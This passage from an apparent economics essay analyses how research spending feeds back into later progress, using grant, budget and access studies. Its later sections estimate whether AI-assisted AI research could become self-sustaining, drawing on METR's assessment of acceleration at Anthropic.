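The estimate was similar with and without the windfall instrument, so either the NIH does not systematically favour areas that are about to take off, or the detailed controls account for most of its foresight. Azoulay and colleagues also present evidence that the windfalls look random once the controls are included. The more serious weakness is that the outcome is patenting by firms, which shows that somebody found a use for the research but not that it made the next discovery easier.

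### Patents by people who received no grant

In a study of small firms, most of the benefit from the firms' research may go to competitors, suppliers or inventors in other industries. Frontier Economics' *Rate of Return to Investment in R&D* (2023), a review for the British government, separates several kinds of spillover. Other firms gain when they can use the new knowledge, but lose when the inventing firm takes their customers or its invention makes their products obsolete. Most estimates combine these effects. Frontier Economics found that estimates for whole industries are close to those for single firms, probably because the gains and losses within an industry roughly cancel out. It advises caution about direct estimates of spillovers because the data are poor, the methods are disputed and there are signs of publication bias.

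Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, used differences in state funding to make these estimates more credible. The US Department of Energy gives research grants to small firms, and some states automatically top up any federal grant that a local firm wins. Two technologies can therefore receive the same federal funding, but one gets more money in total because more of its grant winners happen to be in states that top up grants. Myers and Lanahan compared patenting in the two technologies. They counted patents by anyone in a technology, so the method also covers inventors who learned from a grant winner without citing its work.

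For every patent a grant recipient produced, others who benefited from spillovers produced three more. Sixty percent of the spillovers occurred within the United States, and many were in technologies quite different from those the grants targeted.

The estimate depends on which patents count as related to a grant. The National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5* gives results from an earlier version of the study, which covered grants from 2006 to 2017. That version compared the wording of the department's calls for proposals with that of patents and required a strict, medium or loose match.

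| Match between patent and grant topic | Cost per patent, recipients only | Cost per patent, all US firms | Patents by others per recipient patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | $3.52 million | $2.31 million | 0.5 |
| Medium | $1.27 million | $0.45 million | 1.8 |
| Loose | $1.05 million | $0.30 million | 2.5 |

The last column is the cost for recipients only divided by the cost for all firms, minus one. As the match gets looser, the estimated cost of a patent falls and the spillovers grow. The first row is more relevant to a funder who wants progress on one specific technology, while the last row is more relevant to someone interested in invention generally.

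The benefits also varied by location. With the loose match, each recipient patent came with 2.8 more patents from the same state outside the recipient's city, but 0.8 fewer from the rest of the country. The appendix suggests that firms in other states may cut back their research when a competitor gets ahead.

The top-ups remove the bias that would arise if states picked the best projects, because every local winner of a federal grant gets the extra money. But a state that introduces a top-up may also be helping young firms in other ways, with tax breaks or cheap laboratory space, and some of the patents attributed to the grants would then be due to that other help.

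#### When the comparison group benefits too

Spillovers are a large part of the feedback an analyst wants to measure, but they also distort comparisons between grant winners and losers. Suppose a grant pays for software that makes the winning laboratory 10 percent more productive. The laboratory publishes the code, and everyone else in the field becomes 6 percent more productive. The comparison then shows a gain of only about 4 percent. If everyone else had also become 10 percent more productive, the measured gain would be zero, even though the grant would have been more useful.

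When the comparison group loses from the funding, a study overstates the total effect instead. Among the loosely matched energy patents, the grant recipients' own city and state produced 3.3 extra patents per recipient patent, while other states produced 0.8 fewer. The national total therefore rose by 2.5, but a study that used the other states as its comparison group would estimate a gain of about 4.1.

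Counting everybody's patents solves only part of the problem, because any study that compares research areas still has to assume that money for one area does little for the others. The NIH results make this doubtful, since half of the patents were for a disease other than the one funded. Controls for the year and the scientific field can also hide some of the benefit. If a discovery about cell signalling in cancer helps research on cell signalling in every disease, the controls remove part of that benefit from the estimate as if it were a general trend in the field.

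### Changes in a national research budget

An analyst who studies a whole economy doesn't need to keep a comparison group free of spillovers. The results are also more general. Clancy notes in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that results from a single programme may not represent government research funding as a whole.

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, tracked the American economy after changes in the federal research budget. They recorded the research funding that Congress approved between 1947 and 2019 for five agencies, which account for about 90 percent of federal research spending. They found 257 cases in which an agency's research budget, adjusted for inflation, rose by at least 5 percent or fell by at least 2.5 percent in a year. They then read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to find the reason for each change.

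Fieldhouse and Mertens left out 46 funding changes that were made because of the state of the economy, such as the extra money Congress gave the NIH in the 2009 stimulus package. Most of the remaining changes had long-term aims, such as landing on the moon or reducing deaths from cancer. Fieldhouse and Mertens dated each change by when the money was approved, not when it was spent, because the two can be years apart and people can see the spending coming.

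The comparison group is the same economy at other times. For each quarter up to 15 years ahead, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated how much productivity differed from what earlier data would have predicted. Their controls include past productivity, past research budgets, the use of factory capacity and the share prices of technology, manufacturing and health companies. If investors and members of Congress both see a new technology coming, share prices will already reflect some of its promise, so controlling for share prices reduces the bias that arises when budgets respond to expected progress.

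The main result concerns nondefence research. After an increase large enough to raise the government's research capital by 1 percent at its peak, business productivity (TFP) shows no significant change for several years and then rises slowly. After 15 years it is about 0.2 percent higher than it would have been. Other measures move earlier:

- The number of researchers is up to 0.5 percent higher between about three and eight years after the decision, and later falls below its old path.
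- The number of new doctorates in science and engineering is more than 1 percent higher after about ten years.
- An index of patents weighted by their stock market value is up to 2 percent higher between years 7 and 13, and the gain then fades.

We would expect this order of events if the money paid for research that later proved useful to firms. Private research capital also rose by up to 20 cents for each federal dollar, so government money did not simply replace private money.

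The results do not depend much on the reading of historical documents, since using all budget changes gives a similar answer. They also do not depend only on the space race. When Fieldhouse and Mertens exclude NASA, which received the largest increases, productivity rises by about as much, but the estimate is much less precise.

A harder problem is that state and local governments built more schools, universities, roads and power lines after these budget increases, and infrastructure also raises productivity. Fieldhouse and Mertens use estimates from other studies to subtract its contribution, and conclude that a 1 percent rise in government research capital directly raises productivity by about 0.11 percent. Their 74-year record is also short, with fewer than five separate 15-year periods, and they acknowledge that confidence intervals at such long horizons are often too narrow.

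#### Other evidence on public research

Fieldhouse and Mertens found no lasting productivity gain from defence research within 15 years. They suggest that secrecy slows the spread of the results, but also that the benefits may take longer to appear. Two studies they cite make it hard to conclude that defence research has no civilian benefits. Moretti and colleagues (2025) found that it raises private research and productivity growth in OECD countries. Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025) found that military spending raises output and productivity in the long run, and attributed this to the research it includes.

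Some recent studies of nondefence research use quite different data and agree with the main result. According to Fieldhouse and Mertens, Kantor and Whalley (2025) found that NASA's research spending during the moon programme had persistent benefits for local manufacturing. Dyevre (2024) matched firms' accounts to patents. One of his instruments uses differences in patent examiners' leniency, which make it partly a matter of luck whether an invention gets a patent. He too found large productivity gains at other firms, and estimated that the decline in government research can explain about a third of the slowdown in American productivity growth since the war. Agreement across so many sources of variation is better evidence for a positive effect than any single estimate. The studies agree much less on the size of the effect, partly because they measure different things.

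Even national data leave some feedback out. If 40 percent of the spillovers from energy grants go abroad, American productivity does not include them.

### Changing access to a result that already exists

In all of these studies, extra money pays for new results, which then help later research. Analysts cannot tell from the total effect alone how much of it comes from this feedback. They can measure the feedback separately by studying changes in access, because the results exist either way and only their availability changes.

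Economists have examined changes in access to research in several settings. Furman and Stern (2011) studied biological materials deposited in resource centres, Williams (2013) studied gene sequences held by the company Celera, and Murray and colleagues (2016) studied access to engineered mice. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) used the First World War, which cut scientists off from research in enemy countries.

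In an invented example, a university owns 200 cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories grow for experiments. A legal settlement opens half of them to all researchers. Before the settlement, outside laboratories published 50 papers a year with each half. Afterwards they publish 60 with the open lines and 45 with the closed ones. The usual calculation subtracts the change for the closed lines (a loss of 5) from the change for the open lines (a gain of 10), which estimates the effect of access at 15 papers a year.

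This comparison is valid only if the two halves would otherwise have changed in the same way. If the university chose to open its most promising lines, some of the difference comes from that choice. A change in access decided by a court or government therefore provides better evidence than a voluntary deposit, unless the timing of the deposit was accidental.

The example has a second flaw, which would remain even if a court had chosen the lines by lottery. The total number of papers rose from 100 to 105. If five laboratories' worth of work moved from closed lines to open ones, access added 5 papers, not 15. Researchers who lose access to one gene or mouse usually study another, so the comparison reflects both what they study and how much they discover. Counting all the papers in the field separates the two, but small changes in a large total are hard to detect.

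#### From access to β

With one more piece of information, an access study can say something about β, through the exponent φ = 1 − β that links new knowledge to the existing stock. Suppose a country's researchers lose access to 20 percent of the knowledge they were using, and with the same staff and money they produce 10 percent less. Then

φ = log 0.9 / log 0.8 = 0.47

which would make β equal to 0.53.

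Losing access takes away the help that past discoveries give, but it doesn't bring back the easy ideas they used up. The 0.47 estimate therefore mainly measures the helpful effect, while φ is the net of both effects. The true φ is lower than 0.47 and the true β is higher than 0.53, possibly by a lot. An analyst who used the access estimate as φ would be too optimistic about how long progress can continue. The estimate also depends on the 20 percent figure for the share of a field's useful knowledge held in one archive or country, and there is no obvious way to measure that share.

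#### The missing cost

An access study also starts after somebody has paid for the result, so it leaves out that cost. Suppose making a cell line available costs $20,000 and leads to two more papers. At $10,000 a paper, that is an excellent reason to open archives, but we learn little from it about the return to creating cell lines. If a typical project costs $1 million and only one in five yields a line that anyone else wants, each useful line costs $5 million to create.

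One could try to combine the two kinds of study. Suppose a grant produces one extra paper, as in Jacob and Lefgren's results, and an access study shows that each available paper leads to 0.3 further papers. If those papers are equally useful to others, the total is

1 + 0.3 + 0.3² + … = 1/(1 − 0.3) = 1.43

so feedback adds 43 percent. The weak point is the assumption that the extra paper is as useful to others as the results in the access study. People deposit materials that they expect others to want, whereas the last project above the payline may have produced something that few people need. This calculation is therefore more likely to give an upper bound on the feedback than a central estimate.

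### Separating λ from β by the path of a shock

A steady record of effort and output cannot separate λ from β, but a sudden change in effort can, if one can follow its effect for long enough. Let e be the percentage by which effort is above its old path, and a the percentage by which the knowledge stock is above its own. For small changes, the law of motion gives

da/dt ≈ g_A (λe − βa)

where g_A is the growth rate of A without the shock. While effort is above its old path, the gain builds up at a rate that depends on λ. When effort returns to normal, e is zero and the gain fades at β g_A a year. The rise gives λ, and the decline gives β.

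A single measurement can't do this. The table shows three invented fields. In each, A normally grows at 20 percent a year, and effort is 10 percent above its old path for one year. The other columns give the percentage gain in A after the year of extra effort.

| λ | β | At once | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
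| 0.66 | 1 | 1.32 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

A study that measures A only after five years finds the same gain in all three fields, even though the gain is permanent in one and has almost disappeared by year 20 in another. Even with yearly data, the differences are fractions of a percent, which ordinary fluctuations in a research field can easily hide.

#### Counts of papers and patents

Most grant studies do not measure A at all. They count papers or patents, which are closer to the amount of new knowledge per year. The percentage gain in that amount is

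λe + (1 − β)a

In the second field of the table, the increase in patents is about 4 percent during the year of extra effort and drops to 0.4 percent as soon as the money stops. For any β from 0 to 1, it would drop to 0.5 percent or less. The number of patents falls back almost completely when a grant ends, whatever β is, so the return of the American patent index to its old path after 13 years is not evidence that the earlier discoveries have lost their value.

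Counts like these are better suited to estimating λ, if the analyst knows how much total effort rose. Jacob and Lefgren's 7 percent increase would imply a λ of about 0.17 if the grant increased a researcher's resources by half, and about 0.7 if it increased them by a tenth. The λ for the field is lower than this λ for one researcher, because some grant winners duplicate each other's discoveries.

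#### Delays and later effort

Delays in research spread the gain over time. If some projects finish after two years and others after twelve, the gain rises slowly and stays up for a while, even if each result fades quickly. An analyst who ignores these delays will underestimate both λ and β.

Effort also seldom returns to normal on schedule. After the American budget increases, spending on nondefence research hardly changed for a year and a half, peaked after about six years, and eventually fell below its old path. Universities also trained more scientists, who kept working after the money had gone. The analyst needs the whole path of effort, e, to separate how much of the later change in productivity comes from old results and how much from new effort.

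Fieldhouse and Mertens come closest to having both paths, so it is worth comparing their results with the law of motion. Researchers were at most 0.5 percent more numerous for about five years, which adds up to at most 2.5 percent of one year's effort. With productivity growth of 1.41 percent a year and the λ of 1.33 that Erdil and colleagues estimated from the American record, the gain in productivity should be at most

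0.025 × 1.33 × 1.41 = 0.047 percent

before any fading. The measured gain is about 0.2 percent, four times as much, and even the direct effect of 0.11 percent is more than twice as much. Perhaps nondefence government research does more for productivity than the average research dollar. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that a larger share of it went to basic research, which other economists have argued has larger spillovers. Perhaps the count of researchers misses part of the effort, or the long-run record understates λ. The standard errors are too large to choose between these explanations, but the gap is a reason to doubt that the long-run American series gives a reliable return for public research.

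β is out of reach in these data. The estimates of β for the United States, 3.1 and 5.4, imply that gains fade at about 4 to 8 percent a year, with a half-life of 16 or 9 years. But productivity only begins to rise clearly after about eight years, and the estimates end at 15. In the seven years between, a result would lose only a quarter to two fifths of its value, while further results were still arriving. Measured productivity is near its highest point when the record ends, so there is no decline to measure. When Fieldhouse and Mertens calculate the effect of research capital, they take the rate at which old research loses value from official statistics, and check whether other rates change the answer. The fading is therefore an input to their calculation.

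Fast-moving fields are a better place to look, because gains there fade sooner. With the parameters and growth rate estimated for Stockfish, doubling the testing for one year would make the program roughly 15 percent more efficient than it would otherwise have been, and half of that gain would be gone about three years later. In a frequently tested program, an effect of that size would be much easier to detect than a 0.2 percent change in national productivity. The doubling would have to come from something unrelated to the program's prospects, such as a gift of spare computers, and someone would have to record how much testing took place after the gift ran out.

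## Estimating the feedback when AI systems do part of the research

Research tools are a by-product of research in most fields, but in AI development the product is also a research tool. A language model that a company sells to programmers can also write code for training its successor. The tool feedback, m, can therefore be stronger than in other fields. It can also change with every new model, so estimates from older records will miss most of the feedback.

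### The loop and its threshold

Cunningham and colleagues split this feedback into two steps. If a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency, A, raises capability by m₁ percent, and a 1 percent rise in capability raises effective effort by m₂ percent, then

m = m₁ × m₂

Tools reduce the net difficulty parameter to β − λm. If it falls below zero, progress speeds up as A rises even when the company hires nobody and buys no more computers. That happens when

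r × m > 1

Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration and distinguish it from automation. A company could automate all of its research and still be below the threshold if each improvement made the next one harder by more than better tools made it easier. It could also pass the threshold while people still did much of the work.

Crossing the threshold changes little at first. Suppose, for illustration, that λ and β are both 0.4, so r is 1, and that A triples in a year. If inputs then stop growing, the growth rate of A halves in about four and a half years when m is 0.5, and doubles in the same time when m is 1.25. If m stayed at 1.25, the equation would give an infinite growth rate about nine years from the start, which is a good reason to think m would not stay fixed.

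### Building an effort index

AI companies buy researchers, computing for experiments, and computing that runs AI systems as research assistants (inference). Cunningham and colleagues combine these inputs into one index of effort, which grows at the rate

g_I = S₁g₁ + S₂g₂ + S₃g₃

Each S is an input's share of research spending and each g is that input's growth rate.

Each input's weight should measure how much that input adds to research effort. Its share of spending does this if the laboratory gets as much effort as it can for its money. The last dollar spent on each input then adds the same amount of effort, because otherwise the laboratory could gain by moving money between inputs. If a laboratory spends $30 million of a $100 million budget on researchers, increasing every input by 1 percent costs $1 million and raises effort by 1 percent. Increasing researchers alone by 1 percent costs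 $0.3 million, so it raises effort by 0.3 percent. The elasticity of effort with respect to researchers is therefore 0.3, their share of spending.

This argument assumes that doubling every input doubles the index. This loses no generality, because the index has no natural scale and λ captures any diminishing returns. The argument also assumes that the company can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price. If chips are scarce and the company would buy more at that price, their share of spending understates their contribution. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even if a company does not minimise costs, its spending shares still show what it believes each input is worth.

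One could also subtract the growth of input prices from the growth of total research spending. But no suitable price index exists for AI research, where the price of computing falls every year while researchers' wages do not.

### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmark tests. The index rises by a roughly constant number of points each time training compute is multiplied by a given factor, so a point corresponds to a proportional change in capability. They then estimate the two parts of the threshold for which they have data.

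- Algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year, and so do research staff and experimental computing. The ratio of the growth rates is ln 3 / ln 3, so r is about 1.
- A regression of the index on training computing gives m₁ ≈ 6.5. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a threefold gain in efficiency does as much as three times the computing, about 7 points.

The loop therefore reaches the threshold when

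m₂ > 1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

To reach the threshold, one more point on the index has to add at least 15 percent to effective research effort. Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have been at the threshold if switching to the new model had made its research 15 percent more productive.

Nobody has measured m₂ directly. As a rough guide, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points less. At that time AI had no clearly established benefit for engineers. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold speed-up. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

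ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9 percent a point. The strength of the whole loop, r × m, is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56. To reach the threshold, the speed-up over those 16 points would have had to be nearly twelvefold.

In a 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft.

### How much research does a better model add?

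Anthropic's own staff reported the fourfold speed-up in a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, which is not the model that gives the 16 points. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey of this kind provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, their framing was a problem, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. Cunningham and colleagues agree that fourfold is very likely too high. Technical workers in a broader METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over 16 points would be only 2 to 4 percent per point.

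Speeding up researchers fourfold also raises research effort less than fourfold, because experiments still need computing. Salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing large models, according to a study by Cottier and colleagues (2024) that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If researchers have a weight of one third in effort, speeding them up fourfold multiplies effort by the cube root of four, or 1.6. That is 3 percent per point, and r × m is 0.19. The loop would then have to be about five times stronger to sustain itself. The writer Ramez Naam, using his own calculation in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that it would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger.

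Averaging over 16 points biases the result in the other direction. The threshold applies to the gain from the next point, and early models may have added almost nothing. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those added 17 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the effect per point is probably rising, so a past average of 9 percent does not rule out 15 percent today.

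m₂ can also be estimated without surveys. If a more capable model is equivalent to more copies of a weaker one, the effect of capability on effort equals the number of extra copies one point of capability is worth, times the weight of AI labour in research. Under cost minimisation, that weight is inference's share of research spending. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, derives a similar result for research machines in general: a 1 percent improvement in machines initially speeds up progress by 1 percent times the machines' share of spending.

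Older studies suggest that a point on the index is worth 15 to 30 percent more copies. At 30 percent, the loop reaches the threshold only when inference takes up half of all research spending, and at 15 percent only when it takes up all of it. No company has published this share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the part of its research computing used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not say from what level, so inference may now be a large expense or still a small one.

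### The measured speed-up at Anthropic

Better evidence became available in November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which uses internal test scores, including those of unreleased models, and records of computing and staffing. METR spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

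The main finding is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though Lorica notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

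We can estimate r × m from a speed-up of this kind without a survey. Suppose the feedback appears and then stays at a constant strength, while staff and computing keep growing at their old rates. Once growth has settled, capability improves 1 / (1 − rm) times as fast as before, by the same reasoning that gave r / (1 − rm) earlier. If the rate of improvement doubles, r × m is one half.

| Version of the estimate | Speed-up | Implied r × m |
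|---|---|---|
| METR's central estimate | 2 | 0.50 |
| Only the 80 percent attributed to AI | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| METR's full range | 1.3 to 3 | 0.23 to 0.67 |

The central figure is close to the 0.56 from the calibration, and the whole range is below 1. But the acceleration was only a year old, so growth has probably not settled, and in a loop above the threshold growth would also double before rising further. If AI caused the acceleration, the table is more likely to understate the feedback than to overstate it.

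Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a model with nearly the same threshold to make the general point that fast progress does not show that a loop sustains itself, because money and people can produce it too. A loop that has just passed the threshold may also look like ordinary progress for some time. The delay before a better model leads to better research also limits the pace. In Burtsev's model, an extra gain can't grow faster than the natural logarithm of the loop's strength, divided by this delay. With a strength of 1.2 and a delay of six months, the gain takes at least 1.9 years to double.

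#### How solid is the doubling?

Lorica reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR itself warns that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast by comparison.

Acceleration may instead come from a new type of model, which can raise the growth rate for a while without any feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that METR considered such a breakthrough, along with new data and a burst of hiring, and judged that these might have started the acceleration but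 could not explain why it lasted.

Outsiders cannot check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports that researchers at rival companies complained about the resulting lack of rigour. Some also argued that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing even faster than its capabilities. That objection is compatible with METR's finding about training, because a company can keep training on its old path while it buys far more computing for experiments. The extra progress would then come from a larger I, with no increase in m.

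The study also collected new self-reports, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that staff who used the most capable internal model felt about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If this is taken literally as a doubling of effort, the loop is above the threshold when the two models are less than 4.5 points apart. If researchers have a weight of one third, the doubling adds only 26 percent to effort, and the gap would have to be under 1.5 points. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a speed-up for one person is not the same as a speed-up for the company.

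Anthropic's own threshold, as Rodriguez describes it, is the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July. Two years of progress in one is a measure of speed, and by the formula above, a company could reach and sustain that speed with r × m at one half.

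### Is the return really about 1?

The estimate of r depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and published figures differ. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain, which Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In 2026, Ho estimated a tenfold yearly gain for the whole development process. Using the tenfold figure would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7 percent per point, which the reported 9 percent would already exceed.

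The tenfold figure for efficiency does not fit well with the other numbers, however. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. If efficiency also grew tenfold a year and m₁ were 6.5, the index would rise by 24 or 25 points a year, but Claude took well over a year to gain 16. At least one of the numbers must be too high, and if it is m₁, the threshold goes back up.

#### Gains that depend on scale

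Another problem is that a better algorithm may save much more on a large training run than on a small one. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) that pretraining efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If so, some of the apparent improvement in algorithms comes from having more computing power.

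This matters because the threshold applies to the case where computing stops growing. If effort still triples, a 2.5-fold gain makes r about 0.83 and the threshold 18 percent per point, while a 1.5-fold gain makes r 0.37 and the threshold 42 percent per point. The assumption behind m₁, that efficiency and computing are interchangeable, also fails.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which the available computing limits how much an algorithm can help. If computing is fixed, capability stops rising however good the algorithms get, and m₁ falls to zero. But they note that companies may have developed algorithms for large scales because they expected more computing every year. If computing stopped growing, researchers might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Past records can't show how well that would work.

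#### Growth rates off the balanced path

For chess, the ratio of growth rates was nearly three times the likelihood estimate because Stockfish was off the balanced path. The gap should be smaller for AI research because it would return to the balanced path faster. If λ is 0.4 and effort triples every year, half of any departure from the path disappears in about 19 months, compared with nearly eight years for Stockfish.

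That argument holds for the years before 2025, when AI did little of the research, and the efficiency estimate comes from those years. Applying the same ratio to 2026 data would be a mistake, because progress was speeding up and the ratio would already include the benefit of AI tools.

Research effort has changed as well. Suppose, for illustration, that inference rose from 0.1 to 10 percent of research spending in six months, as its quantity grew 100-fold relative to other computing. Inference would then have an average weight of 5 percent, and the effort index would have grown about 40 percent faster than the calibration assumes. If efficiency had kept growing at its old pace, the ratio would have fallen from 1 to 0.7. Companies could replace this guess with actual figures by publishing their spending shares, as Cunningham and colleagues ask.

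### Can researchers replace computing?

The calibration describes the loop at one point in time. Whether the loop then strengthens or weakens depends largely on how well AI labour can replace computing for experiments when labour becomes plentiful and computing does not. The elasticity of substitution introduced earlier measures this. If it is above 1, a laboratory with few chips can compensate by using more AI labour, for example to choose its experiments better. If it is below 1, adding more of one input eventually achieves little without more of the other.

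Suppose labour and computing start with equal weights of 0.5 and have an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Ten times the labour then raises effort only 1.8-fold, and no amount of labour can more than double it. With ten times the labour, the weight of labour falls from 50 percent to 9 percent. This lowers m, so a loop that started above the threshold could soon drop below it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If a company minimises its costs, we can infer how easily one input replaces another from how the company changes its mix when their relative price changes. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period.

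Whitfill and Wu's two versions of the model gave opposite answers. When they treated computing as a simple quantity, the elasticity was about 2.6, so computing and researchers were good substitutes. The other version counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest AI model. These experiments became more expensive as AI models grew, and the estimated elasticity was −0.1. The elasticity cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate's margin of error includes zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

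Whitfill and Wu slightly prefer the second version, which depends on the number of large experiments a company could run. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they estimated it by multiplying each company's training computing by a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This method makes the number of large experiments almost constant by construction.

Other researchers raised further objections when the results first appeared online. One calculated that the method implied OpenAI spent roughly $30 million on research computing over 2023 and 2024, although the company spent at least $1 billion on research in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied that such an error doesn't change the estimate if it is unrelated to relative prices. A more damaging objection was that companies seemed to spend far more on chips, relative to researchers, than the likely benefit of each would justify. If so,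 companies were not minimising costs, perhaps because they can't hire and train thousands of people at once. That would undermine both this estimate and the spending weights in the effort index.

The discussion also gave a reason why a low elasticity of substitution might not stop the feedback loop. Better algorithms can reduce the compute needed for experiments as well as for AI labour. If doubling A doubles the amount of both that a given amount of compute supports, effective effort doubles even when neither input can replace the other. In that case m is 1, and the loop sustains itself whenever r exceeds 1. This argument fails if useful experiments must keep pace with ever larger models, but a company could stop enlarging its models and study the ones it has.

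We therefore cannot tell from the present evidence whether the elasticity is above or below 1. The answer depends on how large an experiment has to be, which companies could find out for themselves.

### The case for a stronger loop

The calibration models AI as an assistant. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider AI that can do everything a human researcher does. Doubling the efficiency of such a system lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so the elasticity of labour with respect to A is 1 before counting any improvement in their quality. If labour were the only input that mattered, the loop would sustain itself with an r above 1. The 2024 software estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and Eth and Davidson think the true value could be high enough to sustain the loop.

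Davidson told Transformer, in *When AI starts writing itself*, that perhaps only a few dozen top researchers drive the biggest advances today, but a company could run thousands or millions of copies of an AI that matched them. He suggests capabilities might rise a thousandfold in a year. Estimates based on interviews with AI researchers are lower, at 2 to 20 times the present pace.

How convincing this is depends on the weight of labour. If that weight is one third and r is 1, doubling the number of researchers without improving their quality would give a loop of only 0.33. The loop would then reach the threshold only if researchers also became better, experiments became cheaper, or the weight of AI labour rose as companies gave it more to do. All three are plausible, but automation alone does not produce any of them.

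### Where the loop could weaken

Benjamin Jones's model shows how much a few tasks that machines cannot do could limit the gains from automating the rest. Suppose AI does half of all research tasks, at no cost and with unlimited skill, and people do the others. A laboratory with a fixed budget can then move all its money to the human tasks. If tasks can't replace one another at all, the laboratory makes progress at most twice as fast as before. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, it makes progress at most four times as fast. When AI does 90 percent of the tasks, these limits rise to 10 times and 100 times. Automating the last few tasks therefore speeds up research much more than automating the first few.

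The same thing can happen inside the algorithms. Suppose a training run has two parts that each use half of the computing, and AI cuts the computing needed for one of them by a factor of ten. The whole run becomes 1.8 times as efficient, and further work on that part can't make it more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" like this, in which progress accelerates wherever AI can easily check its own work, then slows as the other parts come to account for most of the computing.

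In one experiment, AI agents and people competed to make a small language model train faster. People achieved a 1 percent speed-up for about every $2,500 of labour. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. On this task, running more of the same AI was no substitute for using a better one. The plateau is based on one agent run on a single task, so it may not apply to newer models or other problems.

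Data may be a further limit. Millidge (2025), whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most apparent algorithmic progress comes from better training data. A company can filter its existing text well only once, but it may be able to keep making practice problems for its models, and AI can help write them.

METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic over the following 12 months. Infobae reports that METR was not confident in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

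### Several fields that feed one another

AI can help with research in fields other than algorithms. Better AI helps engineers design chips, for example, and better chips make AI research easier. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for networks of fields that feed into one another in this way, and Cunningham and colleagues apply that rule.

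The rule uses a table with one row and one column for each field. Each entry is the percentage by which the yearly output of new knowledge in the row's field rises when the knowledge stock in the column's field rises by 1 percent. Applying the table repeatedly to a set of gains eventually multiplies them by the same factor each time, called the dominant eigenvalue. If this factor exceeds 1, progress sustains its own acceleration.

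For two fields whose own loops are below the threshold, the condition is simple. Let p be r × m for software alone and q the same for hardware. Let x be the strength of the link from hardware to software research, and y the strength of the link back, each measured as r for the receiving field times the boost to its effort. The pair sustains itself if

(1 − p)(1 − q) < xy

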